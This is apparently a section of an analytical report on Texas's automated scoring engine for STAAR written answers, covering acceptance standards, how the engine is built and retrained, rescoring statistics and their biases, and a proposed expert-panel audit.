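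A grader can also be less accurate for one group without reacting to how that group writes. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues propose "quality-conditioned fairness", which requires a grader to be equally accurate on weak, middling and strong answers. On the smoking item, their trained model made about 1.2 errors per partly correct answer and about 0.2 per empty or complete one. If half of one group's answers were partly correct, compared with a fifth of another's, and the rest were evenly split between empty and complete, the model would make about 0.7 errors per answer for the first group and about 0.4 for the second. This gap would appear even though the model treats answers of the same quality alike.

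### Standards for accepting an engine

Most of the limits that Texas uses come from a 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer:

- The engine's QWK with human scores should be at least 0.70.
- Its QWK should be no more than 0.10 below human-human agreement.
- Its average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

Texas also uses a 2015 limit from PARCC, a group of states that developed tests together. Exact agreement between machine and human scores should be no more than 5.25 percentage points below exact agreement between two human raters. The state applies the limits based on human-human agreement to short answers, and the fixed QWK threshold of 0.70 to essay totals.

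A limit on the average would catch a lenient engine that QWK might miss. A limit relative to human-human agreement allows for questions that are hard to score, but it also lets an engine with lower agreement pass when the human scorers are inconsistent. On a fourth-grade reading question, two human scorers had a QWK of only 0.68, so an engine with 0.58 would have passed, though the Texas engine reached 0.74.

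All 24 questions passed on the full random samples. For short answers, the engine matched the final human score 87.1 percent of the time on average, while two people matched each other 84.8 percent of the time. This comparison slightly favours the engine, because the random samples included answers it had trained on. Also, when two people scored an answer, an expert settled any disagreement, so some of the final scores were better than one person's.

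Texas also checked the engine on held-out answers, where it matched human scores on an average of 87.8 percent of short answers. These answers may have been easier to score, because they came from the retraining data, in which the two human graders had mostly agreed. Even on these answers, the engine's agreement with human scores on one tenth-grade question was 7.1 points lower than the agreement between human graders. That question passed only on the full sample, where the gap was 4.6 points.

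Some newer proposals add requirements that the 2012 limits lack. A bill introduced in the Texas Legislature in 2025 would allow machine scoring of written answers only if the training data represented disadvantaged students, English learners and students in special education, and the engine met the industry's standards for validity and reliability. Representative data would help an engine handle these students' writing, but if people score that writing unfairly, the engine will learn to do the same.

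Florida's slides address a different problem, that human scoring can drift from year to year. If the state retrains its engine, the new version must do well on both recent answers and the original validation answers, so that it still applies the rubric as it was originally interpreted. Texas retrains its engine to match how people are scoring the current test, so the engine also picks up any drift in their scoring.

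None of this would detect an error that graders have shared from the start. Programmes could test an engine the way they already test human graders, with answers whose scores an expert panel has agreed in advance. These should include answers that graders often mis-score, such as good science in poor English.

### What kind of engine Texas uses

Texas redesigned STAAR in 2023, and the new tests have six to seven times as many written answers as before. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), an automated engine scores every English-language answer first, and people then score at least a quarter of them. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the state began using this system in December 2023. The state built the engine using 3,000 answers that had gone through two rounds of human scoring.

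The Texas scoring engine is a trained grader in the sense used here. For each question, the contractor, Cambium Assessment, fits two models to human scores and combines their outputs. For essays, one model learns to predict the first grader's score and the other the second grader's. The Texas Education Agency calls one of the two models "the classical model", and the engine's inputs include measures of grammar, spelling and sentence variety.

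The other is probably a fine-tuned language model. The Florida Department of Education describes Cambium Assessment's engine as a classical model paired with a language model that the company fine-tunes for each essay question. Cambium also says its production scoring uses transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT and GPT.

In a statement quoted by the Hays Free Press, the Texas agency conceded that parts of the scoring engine could count as AI but said the engine was "in no way like ChatGPT". SIIA's *Empowering Educators with Innovative AI-Based Assessment Solutions* (2023), a case study of Cambium, says the company's engine uses "state-of-the-art artificial intelligence". Both descriptions are defensible, because the engine doesn't write text but does learn to score from examples, as the fine-tuned encoders in research studies do.

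The agency also told the Tribune that the engine wouldn't learn from one answer to the next and would always defer to its original programming. It was right that the engine doesn't learn between answers, because the weights stay fixed during scoring. But the original programming was replaced a few days after that spring's tests closed, when the contractor retrained the models on new answers and rescored everything. In its technical report, the agency calls this "reprogramming" and describes people as "programmed human raters".

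People scored 28.2 percent of the 9.7 million reading and writing answers that spring, and their scores replaced the engine's. About a tenth of all answers went to people at random. Most of the other answers people scored were ones where the engine had low confidence in its score. On the short answers in this low-confidence group, the engine matched people 72.5 percent of the time, while two people matched each other 78.9 percent of the time. People agreed with each other less often on these answers than on ordinary ones.

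The first complaints were about zeros. Lewisville's school district saw a "drastic increase" in them in December 2023, and zeros rose across the state. The agency blamed differences in who took the tests, since many students in December were retaking them. It also said that a year earlier only a blank answer could get a 0, while the redesigned test allows a 0 for an answer that lacks structure or evidence. The scoring rules and the scoring method had both changed since the previous December, so it's impossible to tell from the rise alone which was responsible. Having people rescore a random set of those zeros could have separated the effects of the two changes.

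### The rescoring figures

Families and schools can ask for a person to rescore an answer for a $50 fee, which the state waives if the score goes up. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a republished Texas Tribune story, reports 2,758 requests for reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 the next year and 64,489 in spring 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 scores in response to the 2026 requests. The engine had given 58 percent of the original scores and people had given 42 percent.

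We can't tell from the published figures whether the engine makes more mistakes than people, because they don't include how many of the 64,489 rescored answers each had originally scored. The next table shows the share of scores that went up, calculated under three assumptions.

| Engine's share of the rescored answers | Engine's scores raised | People's scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 17% | 31% |
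| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 40% | 30% | 14% |

The first row uses the engine's approximate share of all answers in spring 2024. If schools had sent answers for rescoring in that proportion, people's scores would have gone up almost twice as often as the engine's. If schools had sent mostly answers that people had scored, the engine would look worse. Even the real totals wouldn't make the comparison fair, because the engine passes many of its hardest answers to people.

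Schools also chose which answers to send for rescoring, so those answers aren't a random sample. Schools had good reason to choose answers that might gain points, because Texas rates schools and districts from A to F, largely on STAAR results. The Texas Tribune reports that rescoring added six points to the score of a Galveston middle school that had earned a D, bringing it to 75, and moved the Southwest district from 79 to 80, which is a B.

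The trend in the figures fits this kind of selection. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that nearly 6,200 of about 21,600 rescored tests, or 28 percent, had changed the previous year, when the state was still reviewing requests. In 2026, with three times as many requests, about 21 percent of scores went up. This could happen without any improvement in the engine or the human graders, since schools may have sent the most promising answers first and then less promising ones.

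A higher score on rescoring doesn't prove that the first one was wrong, either. In the random-error example at the start of this section, two equally good graders score the same work, and the second gives a higher score than the first 17 percent of the time. On real short answers in Texas, two people disagree about 15 percent of the time, so roughly 8 percent of scores would go up if another person rescored answers picked at random. For one person's score for ideas in an essay, 16 to 20 percent would go up. The state doesn't lower scores after a review, so the count never includes scores that were too high.

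Agency spokesperson Jake Kobersky defended the system, saying that people remain at the centre of the scoring. He said that scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many scorers, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. The cost argument is serious. The state also notes that scores changed on under 0.5 percent of all written answers on the reading tests. Neither that figure nor the 58 percent is an error rate, because nobody reviewed the vast majority of answers.

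Texas already has most of what it needs to measure how often the engine and human scorers are wrong. In spring 2024, people scored about 926,000 randomly chosen answers without seeing the engine's scores, so each answer has a score from both. An expert panel could rescore 1,000 of them without seeing either score, and would be free to settle on a lower or higher one. If the engine were wrong on 10 percent, the panel's estimate of that rate would be accurate to within about two percentage points. The same answers would also show how often people were wrong.
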